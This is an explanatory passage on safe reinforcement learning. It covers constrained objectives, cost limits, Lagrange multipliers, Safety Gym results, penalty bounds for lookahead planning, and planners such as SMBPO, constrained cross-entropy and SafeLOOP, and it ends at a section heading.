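# Safe reinforcement learning by planning ahead

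## What a safe reinforcement learning agent is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep harm within limits set by its designer. One way to do this is to plan ahead with a model of the environment, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent uses the model to reject or penalise actions whose predicted consequences break the limits. Whether this makes the agent safer depends partly on what "safe" means, because researchers use the word for several requirements, and an agent can meet one without meeting the others.

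### States, actions and rewards

For example, an agent might drive a car behind a lorry on a single-lane road. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the car's speed, the lorry's speed and the gap between them. At each step the agent picks an *action*: accelerate, brake or coast. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, since the lorry's driver may brake without warning. When the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical framework. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A crude example is "brake if the gap is under 20 metres, otherwise accelerate".

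After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress at the task, such as 1 point for each step in which the car keeps up its speed. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Usually a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability.

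That objective does not account for collisions. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car hits something. Suppose that tailgating gains 5 points of return per episode and a collision loses 100. An agent that maximises expected return will tailgate as long as this adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of a collision, a threshold that nobody chose. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei objected to fixed penalties because no formula can convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may prevent the agent from learning the task at all. They added that even a well-chosen penalty shapes only the final policy and does not keep the agent within its limits during training.

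### Cost as a separate number

Their alternative, which most of the field shares, keeps harm out of the reward altogether. At each step the environment returns a second number, the *cost*, which records harm or a broken rule. The agent then faces a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that researchers usually credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^{\,t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

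Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, T is the length of the episode, γ and γ_c are the two discount factors, and d is the limit. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

Ray and colleagues defended the fixed limit by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This argument fits brake wear better than collisions. If future costs are discounted, an agent can meet the limit by postponing harm. With γ_c = 0.99, a collision at step 500 carries less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the start.

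### Three kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways to write a safety requirement, including a limit on expected total cost. Of the other six, two matter most for planning.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of ever reaching a failure state, a state that the designer has marked as a safety violation:

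$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\,s_t \text{ is a failure state for some } t \le T\,\big]\le \delta .$$

The strictest version requires the cost to stay at or below a threshold at every step, with probability 1. Robotics researchers speak of soft, probabilistic and hard constraints, which are the three levels of safety in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021). A "soft" constraint in that paper can be any encouragement to behave safely, not just a limit on expected cost.

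A policy can meet one of these requirements and violate another. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step in a failure state costs 1, and the limit on expected total cost is 25, the figure Ray and colleagues used in their experiments. A policy that avoids failure states in 90% of episodes and spends 200 steps in them in the other 10% has an expected cost of 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is within the limit. But its 10% probability of failure violates a chance constraint of 5%, as well as a rule that forbids failure outright. Conversely, a policy that fails in only 4% of episodes, but spends all 1,000 steps of those episodes in failure states, meets the 5% chance constraint but has an expected cost of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, which exceeds the limit.

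Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever failing is at most the expected number of steps spent in failure states. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of failure can therefore require an expected count of at most 0.05. This limit is conservative, because it also excludes policies that rarely fail but stay in failure for a long time when they do. A limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the probability of failure, since a probability can't exceed 1. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) also criticizes limits on expected cumulative cost as an indirect way to bound the chance of reaching an unsafe region.

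If costs are never negative, limiting their undiscounted expected total to 0 is a hard constraint, because every episode that can occur must then have a cost of 0. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats a limit at the lowest possible cost as a hard constraint. On a real road, however, the only policy that satisfies a hard constraint may be to stay parked. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with a car crash, but warns that they need accurate models and tolerance for conservative behaviour. It recommends soft constraints for preferences and for violations from which the system can recover, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit. Options between limiting the average cost and imposing a hard constraint include limiting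 conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

### The Lagrange multiplier: a price that adjusts itself

Most algorithms for constrained problems go back to a penalty after all, but let its size change during training. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is a price per unit of cost. Writing J_R for expected return and J_C for expected cost, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

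Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy as if each unit of cost took λ points off the reward. Then it measures the cost of the new policy and corrects the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where η is a small step size. With d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, a measured cost of 45 raises the price to 0.7; if the cost then drops to 15, the price falls back to 0.6. Nobody has to guess the right penalty, because the rule keeps raising the price for as long as the agent breaks the limit.

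The rule has two side effects. First, if the penalty weight settles above zero, the cost must have settled exactly at the limit, so an agent allowed 25 unsafe steps will tend to use all 25 whenever harm and reward go together. Second, the correction always comes late, because the weight responds to costs the agent has already incurred, so the agent often swings between recklessness and excessive caution. A common remedy is to use a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, which sets the weight from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in cost.

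### Why learning from experience alone means learning from accidents

An agent is *model-free* if it improves its policy directly from the transitions it has experienced, without learning to predict the next state. Many such agents train a *critic*, a function that estimates the total future reward or cost from a state. Suppose the car's critic is trained on data that contains no collisions. Every cost in the data is zero, so the critic estimates the same cost for a gap of two metres as for a gap of fifty, and nothing in training discourages tailgating. The agent gets no useful signal until the first crash, and that signal may come several steps too late to show which action caused the crash, because the car may already have passed through an irrecoverable state, one that is not yet a failure but from which every course of action leads to one.

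The agent also has to crash more than once. As it becomes more careful, collisions disappear from its recent data and the penalty λ gradually falls, until the agent starts taking risks again. Ray and colleagues described standard model-free methods that keep no store of past experience as limited in principle, because "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that kept exactly to the limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 would still have included 250,000 unsafe steps.

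A *model-based* agent can learn that an action is dangerous without taking it. For example, it can learn from uneventful driving how quickly the car slows under braking, then work out that at 30 metres per second the car will hit a stationary lorry ten metres ahead. It can also run its model many times for each step it takes on the road, and so learn more from the same experience.

But the agent needs a way to recognise that a predicted state is bad. If the designer supplies the rule ("a gap of zero is a collision"), the agent needs no examples of accidents. If it must learn the cost from data as well, it needs examples of harm, just as a model-free agent does, though perhaps far fewer. The agent in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) learns to predict costs from data, along with rewards and the next state, using a store of experience that starts out with random behaviour.

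### Safe in the end, or safe all along

An agent that is safe after training can still cause a lot of harm while it learns. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that methods with soft constraints aim only for a policy that eventually satisfies the constraints, and do not block unsafe actions during exploration. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts such methods with those that give hard guarantees both during learning and in deployment.

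How much this matters depends on where the training takes place. A crash in a simulator does no real harm, so the 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier functions suggests using soft penalties to shape behaviour during training and a hard filter on the agent's actions in use. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world because simulators would be inadequate for many problems, especially those that involve people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced their benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

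To measure harm during training, Ray and colleagues proposed the *cost rate*, the total cost incurred divided by the number of steps. A cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a rate of 0.025. They conceded that a run with wildly varying costs can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average out a bad start.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the experimental evidence in this field comes from two related sets of simulated environments. In one of them, Safety Gym, a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. There are three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The things to avoid include *hazards* (circles on the floor that the robot can pass through), fragile *vases*, fixed *pillars*, moving objects called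 *gremlins*, and wrong buttons. The layout changes at random with each episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

The cost is 1 in any step with an unsafe contact, whatever the source of the harm, and 0 otherwise. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, every episode ran for 1,000 steps, so a robot that entered a hazard could drive out and continue. The total cost therefore measures exposure to danger and poorly represents a crash that would end the journey. A total of 25 could come from one long stay in a hazard or from 25 brief touches.

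The first results showed that safety constraints can greatly reduce reward. When Ray and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, it kept only 24% of its return across the 18 environments with constraints, while its cost above the limit fell to under 3% of the original. None of the constrained algorithms they tried learned to make Doggo walk both safely and usefully.

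In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and enlarged the suite, adding a racing car, a four-legged "ant", tasks with speed limits, several agents acting at once, robotic hands, and more realistic camera images as input. In the speed-limit tasks, PPO with a multiplier cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Navigation was harder because chance plays a larger part in it. The same algorithm still finished above the limit of 25 in six of the twenty navigation tasks with tabulated results. They also found that the PID version of the multiplier spent less of its training far above the limit. They caution that these simulated results may not carry over to complex real-world applications.

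In this literature, "near-zero cost" has a narrower meaning than the words suggest. Huang and colleagues claim it for SafeDreamer based on average cost over ten test episodes of 1,000 steps, with learning switched off. In tasks with camera input, they set the cost limit at 2 instead of the usual 25. They avoided zero because the learned cost estimates can be slightly positive even in a perfectly safe state, so there might be no plan that meets a limit of zero. On a racetrack task, the average cost was 0.43, or about four unsafe steps in ten episodes. That is a large improvement on 25 per episode, but it describes only the finished agent and not the cost rate during training, which is a separate figure.

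A low cost also means little unless the reward is considered with it. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks the robot starts in a safe place, so it could keep its cost at zero by not moving, as Huang and colleagues point out. Some agents come close to doing so. In Ji and colleagues' results for Doggo's goal task, two algorithms scored zero on both cost and reward. Even a perfect test record supports only a weak claim about rare failures. If a policy completes ten independent episodes without an unsafe step, its true failure rate could still be about one episode in four at the usual 95% confidence level.

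## Why looking ahead can prevent failures that reacting cannot

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. The stop takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps for an agent that picks an action every tenth of a second. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road and the car cannot swerve. Once the gap falls below 18.75 metres, a collision is certain, but the cost stays at zero until the car hits the pedestrian, so an agent that responds only to cost has no signal to brake before then.

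Predicting a few steps ahead hardly helps. A 5-step horizon covers half a second, in which the car travels 7.5 metres at constant speed. The planner's rollouts therefore contain no collision until the pedestrian is 7.5 metres away, and a car that brakes fully from there still hits the pedestrian at about 11.6 metres per second. The planner needs 26 steps, one for the action being evaluated and 25 for the longest stop. The horizon needed depends on the situation. At 2.4 metres per second, 5 steps would be enough, since the car could stop within four. At 30 metres per second, stopping takes 50 steps and 75 metres.

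An agent without a model has to learn the braking distance from collisions, and it may later forget what it learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) observed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that even on toy problems, agents with neural networks tend to forget catastrophic states and periodically return to them.

### Failure, irrecoverable and safe states

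*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defines these situations. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a safety threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that no fatal transition will occur. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. Every other state is *safe*. For the car at 15 metres per second, a gap of 15 metres is supercritical. A gap of 19 metres is critical because the car can still stop, but one more step at constant speed would leave 17.5 metres, which is too short to stop in.

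Hans and colleagues used a simplified simulation of a gas turbine as their test case. High fuel flow brings high reward but can set off a damaging vibration, called "humming". At each step the controller can move the fuel level *f* up or down by 0.05. The humming *h* then becomes 2*fh*, with a small minimum value, so it grows whenever *f* is above 0.5. When *f* = 0.9 and *h* = 1, the reward is 3.2, not far below the maximum of about 3.6. But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming climbs to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 8.9, and on the sixth step the reward drops below the fatal threshold of −1. If the controller keeps the fuel up, the humming grows faster. Hans and colleagues thought the problem was particularly difficult because many states with a good current reward lead inevitably to a fatal transition.

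*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) gives a simpler version of the definitions, for problems in which planning a short time ahead is enough to avoid unsafe states. It assumes a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain outcome. The designer specifies the set of failure states. A state outside this set is *irrecoverable* if every possible sequence of actions from it eventually enters the set, and *safe* if at least one sequence stays out forever. A safe action is one that leads to a safe state. The designer doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing how the environment behaves. The agent uses its model to find them.

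Control theorists call the set of safe states the *viability kernel*. Computing it exactly is usually hard, so researchers often use a narrower test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) defines a state as recoverable only if one particular backup policy can return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. A state that fails this test may still be safe under a better backup policy.

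### The argument in five premises

The case for lookahead rests on five premises:

1. The designer has labelled the hazards, so the agent can recognise a failure state when its model predicts one.
2. Unavoidable failure comes soon enough to fall within the planning horizon.
3. The model is accurate enough over that horizon.
4. The search finds a safe plan whenever one exists.
5. The agent measures the right kind of risk. An agent that limits average cost, for instance, may still fail more often than its designer would accept.

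If all five hold and the agent starts in a safe state, it never fails. Before each action, the agent predicts where its options lead. It rejects any action that would put it in an irrecoverable state, because every rollout that begins with that action ends in failure within the horizon. A safe action has at least one continuation without failure, and the search finds it. The agent takes the safe action, arrives in another safe state and repeats the procedure.

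If any premise is false, the guarantee no longer holds, though the agent may still do better than one that never plans. The premise about the horizon most directly separates looking ahead from reacting. Thomas and colleagues assume there is a number H\* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches a failure state within H\* steps. For a car that never exceeds 15 metres per second and faces only stationary obstacles, H\* is 25.

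An experiment with Atari video games showed that the assumption holds for some tasks but not others. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tested five well-known types of trained agent against them. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent. They then added a shield, which ran the game's emulator a few steps forward before each action and blocked actions that led to a violation within those steps. The emulator is the game itself, so its predictions were exact. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiment about the horizon, but nothing about the effect of model error.

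A shield that looked only 3 steps ahead fixed every violated property that Giacobbe and Kroening had classed as simple. In *Assault*, for example, the player loses a life if the gun overheats, and holding fire one frame earlier is always enough to prevent this. In *Bowling*, however, the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin, so a shield that looks 3 steps ahead cannot detect the miss in time to block the throw.

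### How large a penalty must be

Thomas and colleagues used the horizon assumption to derive a rule for setting penalties. They modify the decision problem so that an agent that enters a failure state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. C must be large enough that the best policy avoids every unsafe action, meaning any action that leads to a failure state or an irrecoverable state.

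Consider the most attractive unsafe action possible. It earns the maximum reward r_max at every step until failure, which comes after at most H\* steps, and −C from then on. Its discounted return cannot exceed

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}\;-\;\frac{\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,C,$$

where the first term adds up the rewards before failure and the second adds up the penalties after it.

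Now consider the least attractive safe action. It leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, so even if every later step pays only the minimum reward r_min, the return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better whenever the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

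With a penalty above this value, every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one. The exponent in the proof should be H\* + 1, unless H\* already includes the unsafe action, because the assumption's H\* steps start from the irrecoverable state and the unsafe action takes one step to get there. For H\* = 10, this minor correction raises the required penalty from about 0.11 to 0.12 under the settings below.

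Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that no policy can earn a return above 100. The formula as published gives these minimum penalties:

| Steps to failure (H\*) | Minimum penalty per step (C) | Total discounted penalty at the moment of failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 29 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

The required penalty C is modest when a failure comes quickly, but it grows exponentially with the delay, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant failure while the reward for causing it comes immediately. Suppose a drone flies too far to return on its remaining battery and crashes five minutes later. At ten steps per second, the delay is 3,000 steps, and C must exceed 12 trillion. If a neural network stores its estimates as ordinary 32-bit numbers, adding a reward of 1 to a penalty that large would not change the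 stored value.

A designer can reduce the problem by discounting future rewards less. With γ = 0.999, a 500-step delay needs a penalty of only 0.65, though the critic must then estimate rewards over roughly 1,000 steps instead of 100. Longer time steps also help, because H\* is measured in steps, not seconds. But a car moving at 15 m/s that checks for collisions every half second travels 7.5 metres between checks, so its model could predict that the car will be in front of a pedestrian at one check and past them at the next, without predicting a collision.

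The formula partly resolves Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties, because a designer can use it to calculate a sufficient penalty before training if the environment is deterministic, no failures are acceptable, and H\* is known. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give a more general result for deterministic systems. Under mild conditions, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal policy safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be, and every larger penalty works too. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that an arbitrarily large one can hamper exploration or cause numerical problems in practice.

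### When outcomes are random

These results assume that each action has only one possible outcome. In a random environment, guaranteeing safety can be impossible. If every state carries a tiny chance of failure, for example, every state is supercritical by the definition of Hans and colleagues. Tiny risks also accumulate over many steps. For robots and other agents that nobody resets after a mistake, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the probability of avoiding irrecoverable states as the product of 1 − ε over all steps, where ε is the risk at each step. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding those states for 1,000 steps.

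In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments. They pick a risk threshold p. An action is *p-irrecoverable* if the probability of eventual failure is at least p even when the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and *p-safe* otherwise. They then assume that a p-irrecoverable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. Repeating the comparison between the best unsafe action and the worst safe one yields the condition

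$$C\,(q\gamma^{H}-p)>r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^{H})-(1-p)\,r_{\min}.$$

With p = 0 and q = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. In general, Thomas and colleagues get a minimum value for C by dividing by the bracket on the left, which is valid only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they also note that q can be at most p. This is because an action whose total risk is exactly p cannot have a risk above p within the first H steps if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. Since γ^H is less than 1, qγ^H is smaller than p for any positive threshold, so the bracket is negative. For example, if p = q = 0.05, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the bracket is about −0.005 and the right-hand side is about 0.95, so no positive penalty satisfies the condition.

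The bound can be made to work if the environment has a gap in its risks. Suppose the threshold is 1% and every action that exceeds it leads to failure at least half the time within ten steps. Then q is 0.5, the bracket is positive, and a penalty of about 1.24 is enough. Without such a gap, the bound can't be fixed, because expected return changes smoothly with the probability of failure, while a threshold is an abrupt cutoff.

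Suppose the limit on the risk of failure is 5%, and the agent can choose between an action with a 4.9% risk and one with a 5.1% risk that earns 10 points more. If the penalty for failure is K points, the expected penalties differ by 0.002K, so K must exceed 5,000 before the agent prefers the permitted action. But with a penalty that large, the agent would also give up 10 points to cut its risk from 4.9% to 4.7%, although the limit allows both. If the two original risks were 4.99% and 5.01%, K would have to exceed 50,000. A fixed penalty determines how much reward the agent will give up for a given reduction in risk, and the closer two actions lie to the limit on either side, the larger the penalty must be to make the agent choose the permitted one.

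### SMBPO: a test on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) on the deterministic result. It uses background planning, meaning that it trains a policy on predicted futures and the policy then acts without search. The agent starts with data from random actions, then repeats the following cycle.

1. It runs its current policy for one episode and stores the experience.
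2. It retrains several neural networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states and the reward.
3. It recalculates the penalty C from the formula, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far.
4. It picks stored states as starting points and rolls the policy forward 10 steps from each, choosing one of the networks at random for every step.
5. It updates the critic and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted experience. Whenever the next state is a failure state, the critic's target includes the full future penalty, −C/(1 − γ).

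The agent can learn to avoid real falls from the predicted falls in step 4, provided that someone has supplied a function that identifies a fall. Thomas and colleagues also proved a conditional guarantee for imperfect models whose predictions always include the true next state. Their algorithm departs from that theory by averaging over its networks instead of assuming the worst prediction. They thought the worst-case version was probably too conservative and hurt exploration.

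Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The reward was for moving forward. They removed the standard bonus for staying upright so that the reward would not implicitly include the safety goal. An episode ended in failure if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground.

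The comparison covered four model-free methods. Recovery RL trains a separate policy to take over when a critic predicts danger. SQRL rejects actions that its safety critic rates as too risky, and also adds an adjustable penalty for risk. RCPO subtracts its critic's risk estimate from the reward. The fourth method was a plain Lagrangian baseline. The researchers ran each algorithm with five random seeds and plotted return against the total number of failures during training, which is a stricter test than measuring only the safety of the finished policy.

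SMBPO reached similar or better returns with far fewer failures. The comparison with MBPO, the algorithm SMBPO builds on, is more informative because MBPO uses the same kind of model but has no penalty. MBPO learned about as quickly but failed more often, so the model alone did not make the agent safe. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer failures and slower learning, as the theory suggests.

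In these experiments, SMBPO reduced failures but did not eliminate them, and some were to be expected because the agent begins with random actions. A robot that loses its balance soon hits the ground, which suits a 10-step horizon, but nobody measured H\* for these tasks. Thomas and colleagues say that the horizon should ideally exceed H\*, but warn that lengthening it gives prediction errors more chance to build up, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. A longer horizon therefore makes it easier to satisfy the premise that failure comes within the horizon, but harder to satisfy the premise that the model is accurate.

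### What longer horizons have added since

Recent results still suggest that longer horizons are safer, but with a serious confound. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested horizons of 10, 20 and 30 steps on a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, modified so that an episode ended at the first unsafe contact. Every planner he tried was safer with a longer horizon. But he trained a separate world model for each horizon, so he could not tell whether the longer horizon or the different model improved safety, and he ran only 30 episodes per setting. His main planner also took longer to make each decision, with times rising from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds at 10 steps to 2.2 to 3.6 seconds at the longer horizons.

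At the 10-step horizon, between 93% and 98% of each planner's failures came shortly after a plan that the model already predicted would break the safety constraint. In most cases, the agent had a warning but had not found a safe plan. A horizon that is too short would produce this pattern, because the rollouts would show the danger only after the robot could no longer avoid it. A search that missed an available safe plan would produce the same pattern.

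For a longer horizon to help, the model must also distinguish steps the agent can undo from steps it can't. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares methods for learning embeddings, the compressed descriptions of states in which many world models make their predictions. One method, LeWorldModel, planned well in a three-step search, but its embedding separated irreversible steps from ordinary ones little better than chance. Success at reaching nearby goals is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify irreversible steps.

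A longer rollout may still miss some harms. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that merges a little assertively, causing no collision but setting off a chain of sudden braking further back in the traffic. The paper argues that extending the horizon is not enough, and that a system must also remember near misses, failed assumptions and recoveries and use them to change its later predictions. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the example is a fair challenge to the car problem at the start, where the only harm was a collision with a pedestrian directly ahead.

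## Searching for a safe plan at every step

An agent that looks ahead needs a way to choose among the many futures its model can predict. The standard one, borrowed from control engineering, is *model predictive control*. The agent searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over the next H steps, among those whose predicted cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,\hat c_t\le d_{\text{plan}} .$$

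The hats mark predictions, and d_plan is the limit for one plan, not a whole episode. The agent carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state, and searches again from there. If the lorry ahead brakes unexpectedly, the car's next search starts from the new, smaller gap, so the car acts on the outdated prediction for one step at most. The next search usually takes the unused part of the plan as its initial guess.

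Searching for a plan at every step is called online planning, whereas SMBPO's trained policy acts without searching. Because the agent applies the limit only when it chooses an action, a designer can tighten the limit or add a new one without retraining the agent.

The difficulty is the number of possible plans. With three possible actions at each step, there are 59,049 plans of 10 steps and about 847 billion of 25 steps. If the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the number is infinite. Most planners therefore try a random sample of plans and refine it.

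### The constrained cross-entropy method

Wen and Topcu (2018) introduced a widely used procedure of this kind in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They searched over policies and tested each one in simulation, while later planners use the same procedure to search over sequences of actions inside a learned model. An early example, the planner in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), also uses several neural networks to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. For action sequences, the procedure works as follows.

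1. Draw a batch of plans at random from a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence.
2. Run each plan through the model and add up its predicted reward and cost.
3. Select a fixed number k of "elite" plans. If at least k plans are within the cost limit, take the k with the highest reward among them. Otherwise, take the k plans with the lowest cost, whatever their reward.
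4. Move the mean and spread to fit the elites, then draw a new batch. After a set number of rounds, stop and carry out the first action of the result.

Suppose a batch contains six plans and the cost limit is 1.

| Plan | Reward | Predicted cost | Elite if k = 2 | Elite if k = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | no | no |
| B | 8 | 3 | no | no |
| C | 7 | 2 | no | yes |
| D | 6 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
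| E | 5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| F | 3 | 0 | no | yes |

The planner ranks plans by reward only when at least k of them are safe. Here, D, E and F are safe. If k is 2, the planner ranks these three by reward and keeps D and E. If k is 4, it ranks the whole batch by cost and keeps E, F, D and C. Plan C breaks the limit but still helps to shape the next batch. This is harmless at this stage because the four elites have an average cost of 0.625, against 1.58 for the whole batch, so the next batch should contain more safe plans.

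Step 4 can turn safe plans into an unsafe one. If one elite passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average drives into it. Younger's version of the method therefore also runs the final average through the model. If the average fails the safety check, the method carries out the best single plan from the sample instead.

Wen and Topcu proved that, under technical conditions, the search converges on a solution as the number of rounds grows. But that solution may be only a local optimum, which no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, and the proof does not guarantee that it is safe. In their experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal region, in some versions without entering a bad one. The method found policies within the limit in all four versions of the task, even from unsafe starting points. A standard model-free alternative,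 Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), needed far more samples or ended up outside the limit. When started from a safe policy, both methods left the safe region early in training, but the cross-entropy method returned sooner.

### Critics at the end of the horizon

A planner that adds up reward over H steps ignores everything after them. For example, a robot may have to walk around a long wall to reach its goal, but its horizon covers only a third of the detour. If it is rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, every plan that starts the detour scores lower than standing against the wall, so the robot stays there.

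Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, repaired this with a critic. Their agent, LOOP, scores a plan by its predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate of everything that follows:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t+\gamma^{H}\,\hat V(s_H).$$

The way a planner scores plans can greatly affect how often it succeeds. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent that planned 25 steps at a time had to pass through a doorway to reach a goal 100 steps away. A cross-entropy planner succeeded in 13.3% of attempts when it scored plans by their final distance from the goal in the world model's embedding, and in 73% when it used a learned critic instead. But with a different world model, the critic made almost no difference (49.3% against 52%).

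A critic brings its own errors. Sikchi and colleagues bounded how far the planner's return can fall short of the best possible:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{H,\hat V})\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{H}}\Big[\,C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^{H}\epsilon_v\Big],\qquad C=\epsilon_m\Big(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\,\gamma^{t}+H\gamma^{H}V_{\max}\Big).$$

Here ε_v is the critic's largest error, and ε_p is the return lost because the search misses the best plan. The model error ε_m is the largest difference between the modeled and true probabilities of any outcome of a single step. R_max is the highest possible reward, and V_max is the highest possible critic estimate.

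With γ = 0.99, a 10-step horizon, and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound multiplies the critic's error by 19 and the model's error by about 19,800. For an agent that looks only one step ahead with a perfect model and then relies on the critic, the factor on the critic's error is 198. If the critic is wrong by at most 0.1 points, the 10-step planner has the better guarantee only if the model's probabilities are accurate to within about 0.09 percentage points. These are worst cases, and real planners do much better, but the formula shows that a longer search relies less on the critic and more on the model.

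The bound covers only reward. In SafeLOOP, the version of LOOP with a cost limit, the planner runs every plan through several learned models and rejects it if any of them predicts a cost above the limit. But it counts cost only within the planning horizon and has no critic to estimate later cost. The agent therefore counts reward beyond the horizon but ignores harm there, unless that harm also reduces reward.

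Sikchi and colleagues saw no extra harm from this imbalance in their tests. One task rewarded a simulated radio-controlled car for driving around a circle of 1 metre radius while staying inside a circle of 1.2 metre radius. The best technique was drifting, a controlled slide whose benefit comes only after the planning horizon. SafeLOOP learned to drift, which planners without a critic never did, and had the fewest violations during training. In two Safety Gym tasks, it earned more reward than three model-free methods and needed far less experience.

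### SPOWL: a planner that must beat a safe policy

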